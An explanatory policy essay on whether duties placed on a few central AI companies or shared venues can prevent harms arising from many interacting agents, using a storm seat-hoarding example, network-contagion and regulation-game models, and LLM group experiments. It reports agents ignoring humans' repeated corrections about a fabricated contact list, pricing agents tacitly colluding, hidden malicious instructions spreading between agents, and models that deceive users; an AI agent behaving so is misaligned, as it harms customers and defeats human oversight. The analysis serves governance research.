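# Can duties on a few central companies prevent harms that arise when many AI systems interact?

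## The proposal, the objection and an example

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions with limited human direction. Given a goal, such as booking a trip, it acts through its tools (a web browser, a payment account, a company database), checks the result and tries again if needed. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and private users use them for errands. As agents become more common, those with different owners will interact more often, either because their owners planned it or because the agents happen to be working in the same place.

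Many proposals place the main legal duties for what AI agents do on a few central companies, above all those that train the leading models. The main objection is that some harms arise from interactions between agents rather than inside any one agent, and a central company can neither see nor stop those harms.

For now, this dispute is partly about the future. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of firms for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Most kept agents on internal work that a person or a program could check, or gave customer-facing agents very narrow jobs. But the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI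 Agents*, so lawmakers may have to assign the duties well before they can count the harms.

### How an AI product is layered

Even an ordinary customer-service chatbot has several makers. In an example from *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and users personalise it. An agent has more parts. Reid and colleagues divide it into a model, which plans; a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back; and a scaffold, which gives the model its tools and memory. This division matters for regulation because a checkpoint at which a person must approve the next step is part of the harness, and a company that supplies only the model does not write the harness.

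Model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose models and offer them to others. An agent builder adds the harness and scaffold and may sell the finished agent as a service. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an insurer whose agent reads claim forms. The user is whoever gives the agent its tasks. A host, usually a cloud company, supplies the computers that run the model. Agents with different owners interact in a shared venue, such as a marketplace, platform, registry or payment system.

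Real companies work at more than one layer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. They treat the industry as a network, in which one firm is "upstream" of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on. An upstream firm influences everyone who builds on it, directly or through other firms.

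Knowledge is spread more widely among the companies involved. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while builders and deployers know more about the agent's purpose and where it will run. The AI Act barely covers some participants. Firms that make the tools an agent uses often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, although an agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on those tools.

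### Why regulators look to the centre

A hub is a company or body through which so much AI activity passes that a rule for the hub affects many others. Model providers and shared venues are examples. A hub duty is a legal obligation that a hub has because of its central position. An ecosystem-wide duty applies to every participant of a kind, such as all deployers, whatever their size. In *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), the think tank CERRE leans towards ecosystem-wide duties for products already in use, and wants "accountability across the value chain" instead of fixed roles. It still sees some use in giving one actor primary responsibility before a product reaches the market, because that avoids duplicated paperwork.

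The case for duties on model providers starts from the point that every system built on a model inherits capabilities fixed in training, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Because one model serves many purposes, no single application shows its full range of capabilities. Repairing the same defect separately in each application is also wasteful. If a model tends to reproduce sensitive material from its training data, Gardhouse and colleagues reason, a fix in the model is more reliable than a separate safeguard from each agent builder. *Recital 101* of the AI Act uses similar reasoning, giving providers of general-purpose models "a particular role and responsibility" because so many downstream systems may be built on their models.

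Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest argument for regulating a few large firms. By their count, five to ten companies in the United States build the most advanced systems. Some of the risks that worry them most, such as a model that deceives the people who rely on it, develop during training, and users can rarely detect them. Sometimes the users would be the victims, and it makes little sense to require victims to prevent a fraud against themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight when the firm's own processes fail. For that reason, US law largely regulates banks as firms, with requirements that vary by size.

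They also worry about the burden of the alternative. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any use that materially affects a consumer's access to jobs, loans or similar goods. As they read the bill, a company that only advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Their own rule would cover only firms whose annual spending on advanced AI research and development exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion.

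A few large firms are also easy to find. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could follow the scarce chips and electricity to the companies that used them. That advantage may be fading. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for defining the regulated group by a firm's spending rather than the size of its models. They cite o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

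California and New York have placed safety duties on large developers, and the advocacy group ARI, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, counts three US states with such statutes. But this is far from a worldwide practice. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. The duties they found fell mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms already supervised by a sector regulator. Apart from the EU, none had a binding rule requiring model developers to evaluate their models.

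### The objection and its two versions

An interaction harm results from how several AI systems affect one another, and nobody can trace it to a fault in any one of them. The idea is close to what Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from the parts one by one. Unlike emergent behaviour, an interaction harm may be deducible from the parts, since it can follow by simple arithmetic from rules that are sensible for each agent to obey.

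In the objection below, visibility means an actor's ability to detect that a harm is forming, and control means its ability to change the outcome once it knows.

1. A duty prevents a harm only if the holder of the duty can see the harm and can change the outcome.
2. For interaction harms, central actors often can do neither.
3. So hub duties leave these harms unaddressed.

Several papers support step 2. Neumann and Singh describe "visibility and control gaps" along the whole chain, where typically each party sees and controls only the components it manages and nobody observes them all. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem" and think it gets worse when agents communicate with one another, because an effective response then needs information about the whole ecosystem that no single actor can obtain alone. Testing the model more thoroughly does not fill the gap. *Comprehensive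 AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot assess miscoordination, conflict or collusion by examining a model in isolation.

Step 1 is too strong. A company that limits how many reservations its agents may hold will reduce hoarding even if it never learns that there is a shortage. Somebody has to foresee the problem, but that may be the lawmaker who wrote the rule. A duty can also create visibility where there was none. Gardhouse and colleagues propose, as a start, that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that the AI Act already requires companies to collect. Control is harder to do without, but a hub with partial control may be able to reduce a harm that it cannot end.

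Step 2 rests on an unstated assumption about who the central actors are. A firm that only supplies a model through an interface sees little of what happens afterwards, but one that also builds the harness and runs and hosts the agent sees much more. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that safety often depends on the system around a model rather than on the model itself. They still favour duties on the large developers because they expect those firms, or others they delegate to, to build and control most of the widely used systems. If they are right, the developers are better placed than the objection allows. That would not settle the matter, because even a firm that runs its own agents from end to end does not run the agents they interact with.

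The objection also has a strong and a weak version, which people tend to confuse. The strong version says that hub duties are useless against interaction harms, and that lawmakers who want to prevent those harms should put their effort elsewhere. The weak version says that hub duties help but are insufficient, so other measures are needed too. One clear case in which a hub duty substantially reduces an interaction harm is enough to refute the strong version as a general claim. Refuting the weak version is much harder, because it requires showing that hub duties suffice across the harms that matter. The three steps above support at most the weak version, because the word "often" in step 2 allows exceptions.

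### Three kinds of harm

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) notes in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily a safe system. Such a system can go wrong in at least three ways, and different people are in a position to act in each case.

Copies of one model can share a fault. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. A thousand instances of one agent may make the same mistake in the same minute, whereas a thousand clerks would probably make different ones. This case fits the definition of an interaction harm only loosely, because there is an identifiable fault and it lies in the model. The harm becomes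 large because the failures coincide. This case also best suits a duty on model providers, because the provider can look for the flaw before release and repair it for everyone at once.

Harm can also spread from agent to agent. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should contain 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that a real list had recently been corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although human participants repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. The first error is traceable, but most of the damage came from how the other agents responded to it. A model provider might train its agents to be less credulous, but the more direct remedies,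 such as fixed formats for agents' messages to each other or a saved earlier state to return to, would have to come from whoever runs the agents or the space they share.

Strategic interaction may cause harm without any error. Suppose two sellers' pricing agents track each other's prices. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and both learn that this is profitable. Customers pay more, though neither owner asked for collusion and the agents never exchanged a message. An evaluator who tested either agent alone would find a competent pricing tool. Only someone who can see both sets of prices can detect the pattern, and it ends only if someone can change what the agents are allowed to do or what they gain by it. Strategic interaction can also cause shortages, when each agent takes a little more than it needs from a common stock because the others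 are doing the same.

### An invented example: seats after a storm

In this invented example, a storm cancels a day's flights. Ten thousand travellers each tell an AI agent to get them home, and 15,000 seats remain on trains, buses and later flights, all in one shared booking system. Each agent places a temporary hold on three seats while it compares prices and arrival times, so the first 5,000 agents hold all 15,000 seats. The other 5,000 travellers find none and give up before those agents release the two seats they don't want, even though there were enough seats for everyone.

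No agent malfunctioned. Placing three holds is a sensible precaution for a traveller who expects everyone else to place three, and a tester who tried one agent on a quiet day would have judged that it worked well.

Now suppose the law requires one model provider, whose model runs 40% of the agents, to limit each of those agents to holding one seat. The provider can do this without knowing that there is a storm. The average number of seats held per agent falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. If the agents arrive in random order, about 6,820 travellers (15,000 ÷ 2.2) get a seat and about 3,180 still go without.

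| Who limits agents to one hold | Average hold | Travellers with a seat | Travellers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| A model provider serving 40% of agents | 2.2 | about 6,820 | about 3,180 |
| Model providers serving 75% of agents | 1.5 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The shared booking system | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |

The strong version of the objection fails in this case because some 1,820 more people get seats under the duty on the provider, but the weak version holds because most of the original shortage remains. The size of the remaining shortage depends on the share of agents the duty covers. If a share *s* of the agents hold one seat each and the rest hold three, the average is 3 − 2*s*. Everyone can travel once the average drops to 1.5, which happens when *s* reaches 75%. A duty on providers could reach that share through one dominant provider or several providers under the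 same rule. An ecosystem-wide duty on deployers could also reach it, if deployers responsible for three-quarters of the agents complied.

The provider's own customers gain no advantage over its rivals' customers. Everyone's chance of a seat rises from 50% to about 68%, because it depends on how early an agent arrives, not on how many seats the agent would take. But the provider's customers give up their two spare options, while its rivals' customers keep theirs. A provider that restrained its agents voluntarily would offer a slightly worse product for the benefit of strangers, which is a reason to expect little restraint without a legal duty. If the duty binds only one firm, some of its customers will also have a reason to switch.

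The booking system is much better placed to prevent this. If it accepts only one hold per traveller, all 10,000 get a seat and 5,000 seats are left over. It can enforce that cap without identifying which model an agent uses or who built it, but it must be able to link holds that belong to the same traveller, since an agent that can open three accounts can evade the cap.

Nobody can impose the cap without the shared booking system. Suppose that the same seats are spread over dozens of bus, rail and airline websites. Each company can allow one hold per customer, but an agent can still take one seat from each of three companies because none of them can see the other two holds. This is an open environment, where agents meet through public infrastructure that no single party governs. It is the last of the three tiers into which Reid and colleagues sort deployments. The model provider's partial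 limit would still work there, but it would leave about 3,180 people behind.

So "hub" can mean actors with quite different powers. A model provider can set rules that apply in any venue, but only to agents that use its model. A venue operator can set rules for every agent that enters, whoever made it, but only while the agent is there. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the operator as having a duty of its own. On this view, a platform that lets agents interact without restriction or moderation has made a design decision, and a court could ask whether it took due care, much as it could ask of a developer that left out a content filter. Evidence that model providers cannot prevent a harm therefore does not show that a venue operator couldn't, though the first question in each case is whether there is a venue.

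## Mathematical models: when acting on a few central points is enough

In the storm example, each extra agent covered by the duty freed some seats, so a provider with 40% of the agents could free a useful number. Other harms respond differently to partial coverage, and two mathematical models help explain why. One treats harm as an infection that spreads between the nodes of a network. In this model, a rule for the best-connected 1% of nodes may stop the infection almost completely or achieve very little. The other is a game between a model provider and a company that builds on its model, in which a safety rule for the wrong company can make the product less safe.

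### Spread through a network

A network consists of nodes and the links between them, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. Here a node can stand for an agent, and a link for any channel through which one agent's output becomes another's input, such as a message or a shared file. In the standard model of an infection that leaves no immunity, an infected node transmits along each link at a rate λ and recovers at a rate of 1. For an agent, the infection might be a false belief, such as belief in the invented contact list that a group of agents tried to recover, or a malicious instruction hidden in text. The agent recovers when somebody clears its memory, but the next message may infect it again.

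If λ is low enough, the infection dies out. Above some threshold it persists. In 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that this threshold can vanish altogether when some nodes have vastly more links than others. For a network with uncorrelated links, meaning that a node's degree tells you nothing about the degrees of its neighbours, the threshold is

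λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees.

The derivation in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* starts from ρ_k, the share of nodes with *k* links that are currently infected. This share changes at the rate

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ

The first term is recovery, and the second is new infection. A healthy node has *k* links, each of which leads to an infected node with probability Θ. Setting the rate to zero gives the steady state, ρ_k = λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ). But Θ also depends on ρ_k, because a link is more likely to lead to a node that has many links. Θ = 0 (no infection) always solves these two equations together, and a second solution with a lasting infection appears only when λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ exceeds 1.

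The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average degree of a node that you reach by following a link. It can be far higher than the average degree of all nodes, because well-connected nodes are at the end of more links. An infection travels along links, so it often reaches the nodes that can pass it to the most others.

### Two networks with the same average

If every node in a network has 4 links, the threshold is 4/16 = 0.25. In a second network, 1% of the nodes have 200 links and the rest have 2. The mean degree is almost the same, at 3.98, but the mean squared degree is 403.96, so the threshold is about 0.01. The node at the end of a randomly chosen link now has about 101 links on average instead of 4, and an infection 25 times weaker can persist.

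The table gives the threshold after removing some nodes and their links. The calculation assumes that the removed nodes' links were spread at random over the network.

| Network | Nodes removed | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes have 4 links | Any 1% | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| 1% have 200 links, the rest 2 | 1% at random | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 1% have 200 links, the rest 2 | Half of the 200-link nodes | 0.0099 | 0.019 |
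| 1% have 200 links, the rest 2 | Nine in ten of the 200-link nodes | 0.0099 | 0.087 |
| 1% have 200 links, the rest 2 | All of the 200-link nodes | 0.0099 | 0.67 |

In the even network, no small group of nodes matters much, so a regulator gains almost nothing by singling out 1% of them. In the uneven network, the 200-link nodes hold just over half of all link ends. Removing them cuts each of the other nodes' two links with a probability of about one half. The mean degree falls to 0.995 and the mean squared degree to 1.49, which gives the threshold of 0.67. Even that figure understates the effect. The remaining nodes form only short chains, and a typical node is in a chain of about three, so an infection cannot travel far however easily it spreads.

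Removing a busy node would also stop much useful traffic (about three-quarters of all links in this example). A legal duty would more plausibly require the node to check what it passes on. Perfect checks would block the infection there as completely as removing the node, while still letting harmless messages through.

The rows for partial removal matter most for hub duties. Removing half of the 200-link nodes only doubles the threshold, and removing nine in ten still leaves it below 0.1. Nearly all of the benefit comes from removing the last few. An infection with λ = 0.1 would persist if the rule missed a tenth of the busiest nodes and would die out if it covered them all. So a duty on shared venues might do very little against contagion if it exempted a few large ones or could not reach them abroad, whereas the same duty would still have freed a fair number of seats after the storm.

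### Venues and providers in the network

A shared venue fits this picture well, since it can be a node through which many messages pass. A model provider fits it less well, though it can make its own agents harder to infect wherever they are in the network.

Suppose the provider with 40% of the agents makes them all immune, and those agents are no better connected than the rest. In the even network, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.36. In the uneven one, it rises only from about 0.01 to 0.016, because 60% of the agents with 200 links run on other providers' models. To raise the uneven network's threshold to 0.25, providers would have to immunise about 97% of all agents. They could immunise far fewer if their models ran the best-connected agents, so a provider's share of those agents is more informative than its share of the market.

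In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to *k* raised to the power −γ, so a few nodes have enormous degrees. If γ is above 2 and at most 3, the mean squared degree grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold falls toward zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, contrasted this with networks where very high degrees are exponentially rare, which keep an ordinary threshold. Real networks are finite, however, and the review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that finite scale-free networks also have a positive threshold. Real networks of agents may or may not be this uneven. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found heavy-tailed activity on the agents' social network Moltbook, but they measured posts, comments and subscriptions, which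 are not the same as the contacts that carry an error.

The same review describes a simpler model, without recovery, in which an infection in a scale-free network reaches the most connected nodes first, then progressively less connected ones. If agents' errors spread the same way, the operator of a busy venue would be among the first to encounter them, though it would still have to recognise them as errors.

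### How far to trust the threshold

These results depend heavily on the assumption that links are uncorrelated. With correlations, the threshold depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records which kinds of node link to which. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* uses this relation to show that the threshold still vanishes in large scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3. In a finite network, correlations can change the threshold considerably. If the 200-link nodes in the example connected only with one another, the threshold would be 0.005, and if they connected only with 2-link nodes, it would be about 0.05. In the first case, breaking up the cluster of 200-link nodes would not protect the other 99% of nodes, because they were never exposed to it.

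The formula is also exact only when the network's links are constantly reshuffled, as Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) point out in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. They found that on fixed networks where nodes can be reinfected, the threshold falls to zero as the network grows, even when γ is above 3, where the formula predicts a positive threshold. The formula is more accurate when recovery brings lasting immunity. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) explains that the formula fails because fixed networks contain local structure that a list of degrees cannot describe.

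Agents that keep meeting new trading partners in a marketplace are closer to the reshuffled case, and agents connected in one company's workflow are closer to the fixed one, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single threshold in the table. The comparison between even and uneven networks is more reliable, as is the finding that covering most, but not all, of the central nodes helps little.

### Steering is harder than containing

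Some research on networks seems to suggest that acting on a few central points is not enough. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási studied how many nodes an outsider must push directly to bring a whole network into any state the outsider chooses. They found that these "driver nodes" tend not to be the highly connected ones. Sparse, uneven networks needed the most driver nodes, even though acting on a few highly connected nodes looks most promising there.

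For example, suppose one central node sends signals to three others, each of which simply responds to what it receives. Pushing the centre moves all three together, so it cannot raise one while lowering another. The method of Liu and colleagues calculates the number of drivers by taking the number of nodes and subtracting the size of the largest set of links in which no two share a starting point or an end point. Here that set has only one link, because all three links start at the centre, so the method gives 4 − 1 = 3 drivers, which are the centre and two of the receivers.

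Cowan and colleagues replied in 2012 that this result depends on ignoring how nodes behave on their own. Left alone, most real components drift back towards a resting state. If the model includes this drift, a single input signal is generally enough to control the network, however many connections each node has. In the small example, if the three receivers drift back at different rates, a well-timed series of pushes on the centre can bring them to any combination of values. Müller and Schuppert had already objected in 2011 that biologists reprogram cells with only a few inputs, since they want to move a cell between states that cells actually adopt, not into every mathematically possible state.

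That objection also applies to law. A regulator who wants to prevent a shortage of seats does not need to decide which traveller takes which train. Capping the holds rules out the shortage and leaves everything else to the agents. The finding about driver nodes would count against hub duties if those duties were meant to steer the whole system, but preventing a harm usually requires much less control.

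### A game between two companies

Companies adjust to rules, and a duty on one may change what another does. The models so far leave this out, because they assume each node obeys the rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) include it in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Their model has two players. A provider makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a market, for example to summarise doctors' notes.

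In the simplest version, the product has a single attribute, safety. The regulator first announces a minimum level for one company or both. The provider then brings the model to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀. Safer products earn more, and the companies split the revenue. Their profits are

Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

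Here *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set each company's costs. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can also withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

If both cost parameters are 1, *r* is 2 and the shares are one half, the provider's profit is β₁ − β₀² and the specialist's is β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². We solve the game by starting with the specialist, who moves last. Each unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue, so it adds safety until the next unit would cost as much, which happens at 0.5. The provider knows this and makes the same calculation, so it also contributes 0.5, which brings final safety to 1.0 without any rule.

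| Minimum level | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 for the provider | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| 2.0 for the specialist | 0.59 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 1.0 for the provider, 2.0 for the specialist | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the rule makes the product less safe, even though the unregulated product already exceeded the minimum of 0.8. If the provider contributes nothing, the specialist must now raise safety to 0.8 on its own to sell the product, and it still makes a small profit. The provider gives up some revenue but saves its entire cost, so its profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring and describe it as free-riding on the specialist's obligation.

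A minimum of 0.8 for the provider has no such side effect. The provider complies and the specialist still adds its usual 0.5, which brings final safety to 1.3. The provider loses a little and the specialist gains a lot. In this model, a rule that binds only the provider never backfires.

### What makes backfiring disappear

The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than the theorem. As Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a rule is "weak" in the technical sense if it sets a minimum at or below the safety level that the companies would have reached anyway. Even among weak rules for specialists, many are harmless. In the example, a minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, because the provider earns more by carrying on as before. Only minimums between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce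 safety.

A duty set above 1.0, the unregulated level, removes the problem by definition, because the specialist must deliver more than that level or leave the market. In the fourth row of the table, a strict duty on the specialist alone reaches 2.0, twice the unregulated level, so the paper does not prove that duties on downstream companies fail. The last column shows a drawback. The provider contributes just enough to keep the specialist in the market and takes all the profit, so a specialist with any other expense would leave.

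With these numbers, a provider-only rule cannot raise final safety above about 1.87, because the provider would abandon the product if the rule required it to reach a level above about 1.37.

With minimums for both companies, safety reaches 2.0 and each earns 1.00 instead of 0.75. They could in principle have agreed to this without a regulator. But if the provider invested 1.0 as agreed, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.5, earning 1.25 and leaving the provider with 0.50. The provider foresees this, so it never invests the 1.0. Laufer and colleagues see the rule as valuable because it lets each company rely on the other, and they suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

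The two minimums must still be high enough. If the specialist's is 0.8 and the provider's is 0.2, the provider drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and final safety falls to 0.8 as before. If the provider's minimum is raised to 0.25, the provider no longer gains by cutting back, so it returns to 0.5 and the product's safety returns to 1.0. The main purpose of this hub duty is to stop the specialist's duty from reducing safety, and in this case a modest minimum, half the level the provider would choose by itself, is enough. If the specialist's minimum is closer to 1.0, the provider's must be higher, but it never needs to exceed 0.5.

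The smaller the provider's share of the revenue, the less it gains by free-riding relative to what it loses, and the narrower the range of harmful rules. If the provider receives a tenth of the revenue instead of half, only minimums between 0.95 and 1.0 backfire. But Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists in every one-attribute game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue. Rules can also backfire when the companies negotiate the split after learning of the rule. In 49,686 simulated games, the companies could divide the revenue to maximise the sum of their profits, the product of their profits or the smaller of the two, and some rules backfired under each method.

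Those simulations used a fuller version with two attributes, safety and performance, where the result depends on how their costs interact. If work on safety makes performance much more expensive, unregulated companies may invest only in performance. Safety is then already zero, so a rule cannot lower it. Laufer and colleagues prove that if the unregulated market rewards some investment in both attributes, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire. To show that both companies can gain from a rule, they must also assume that safety and performance do not reinforce each other too strongly. If the two do, the market may already encourage enough joint investment, and a rule could raise safety without making either company richer.

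One might object that a specialist often cannot make up for a provider's neglect. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East that a company building clinical software cannot easily identify flaws inherited from the underlying model. The game can roughly represent this difficulty as a higher cost for the specialist. If *c*₁ is 4 instead of 1, unregulated safety drops to 0.625, and every minimum for the specialist between about 0.38 and 0.625 backfires. These make up about 39% of all minimums below the unregulated level, up from 25%, so the objection strengthens the case for including the provider. If some flaws cannot be repaired downstream at all, the game no longer applies, because it adds up the two companies' safety work as if one company's could replace the other's.

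Other simplifications are harder to assess. The mathematical model assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and punish every breach. It also assumes that the specialist never makes the AI model less safe, although the paper acknowledges that adapting an AI model can degrade its safeguards, especially when its weights are open. The proofs cover one provider and one specialist, and the paper leaves open what happens when several compete. Laufer also cautions that the mathematical model does not measure any existing law. It gives a reason to expect free-riding, but how much occurs in practice is an empirical question.

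### Harms that fall outside both models

The network model suits harms that spread from agent to agent, but not all harms do. The travellers' agents after the storm passed nothing to one another, and neither did the two pricing agents that learned to match each other's increases. A flaw shared by a thousand copies of one AI model can affect them all at once, even if they are not connected. These harms have no spreading rate to push below a threshold. The network model also treats each contact as an independent chance of infection, whereas an agent may accept a false claim only after several others have repeated it.

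The game has a different gap, because each company's profit depends on the safety of one product and the equations include no other product. The game describes how a chatbot becomes safe or unsafe before it interacts with another company's chatbot. Two finished products, each at 2.0, could still hoard seats or raise prices together.

The mechanism implies that a minimum safety level for the specialist cannot backfire when it targets interaction harms, though Laufer and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. An agent's restraint mostly benefits strangers, so this kind of safety would earn almost no revenue in the game, and neither company would supply it without a rule. The provider would then have no voluntary effort to withdraw in response to the minimum. Either company could carry the duty, provided that the product's performance earns enough to keep both in business. The better choice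 would be whichever company can restrain enough of the agents.

For the same reason, it no longer follows that regulation leaves both companies better off. They may still favour a rule that also binds all their rivals, because their own customers gain when other agents hold back. To estimate that gain, a model would need to include the number of competing agents, the stock they compete for and how each agent responds to the others.

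## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can put several language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into a small artificial group and record everything they do. These experiments can test whether agents that behave well alone cause harm together. A few also compare remedies, which gives some evidence about who could prevent the harm.

### A group preference that no single agent has

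Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

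A shared letter harms nobody, but groups of agents showed a bias that tests of individual agents did not detect. The researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and asked agents with no history to choose thousands of times. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. When groups of the same agents played, one letter became the convention more often than the other.

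The group's bias came from how each agent reacted to its history. With no history, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B picked M 51% of the time. After failing twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, an agent picked M 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the opposite history would pick Q 85% of the time, but it did so only 45% of the time. By the third game, agents were choosing M 56% of the time overall, and each success with M made the next one more likely.

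The researchers found the cause by giving a single agent different histories. A model provider could do the same before release, so in this case it doesn't need to observe a real group. It does need to guess which histories matter, because an evaluator who tested this model only with an empty history would find nothing wrong.

Adding a few agents that always played the other letter could also overturn a settled convention. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. For Llama 3 70B, 2% meant about one agent in a group of 48.

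Critics objected that the models might be repeating training data about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) conceded that more work was needed and pointed to new results on group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reported those results in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, finding that interaction can amplify a model's bias, create a new one or override the model's own preference, and that the effect doesn't change steadily as the group grows. Whether deployed agents behave this way matters more to a regulator than where the behavior came from, but the origin is still relevant because behavior learned from texts about games might not appear in other tasks, such as booking trains.

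### When agents follow a wrong majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied opinions instead of letters. Each group had 50 copies of one model and two positions to choose from, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' positions and stated its own. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of positions.

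Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first position minus the share that support the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first position closely followed

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *h* measures the model's own leaning, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

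If β is large and *h* is small, a group that starts on the side its agents slightly disfavour can stay there. For example, if β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split picks its preferred position 60% of the time, but only 6% of the time if it sees 90% of the others on the opposite side. The group then settles with more than 96% of agents on the disfavoured side. With the same β and *h* above about 0.27, the group would always move to its preferred side.

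For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call these stuck states misaligned, meaning only that the group holds the opposite of the position it would reach from an even start. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as cats and dogs.

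Adding agents temporarily can have a lasting effect on a group. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's position only while they were present. For some other pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change its position permanently.

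Since β and *h* are properties of the model, its provider can measure them and try to change them in training. Measuring them requires only one agent and an invented list of other agents' positions. The choice of model also clearly mattered. Groups of Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on a question about gender, while groups of Llama 3.1 8B always returned to their usual side on that question.

A provider may not need to supply most of the agents either. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the equations imply that the wrong majority collapses once about 10% of all agents hold the preferred position regardless of what the others do. Partial coverage works much better here than in the infection model, where missing a tenth of the busiest nodes left a lasting infection. However, the calculation assumes that every agent sees every other agent. Agents that never yield to a majority would also fail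 to follow it when it is right.

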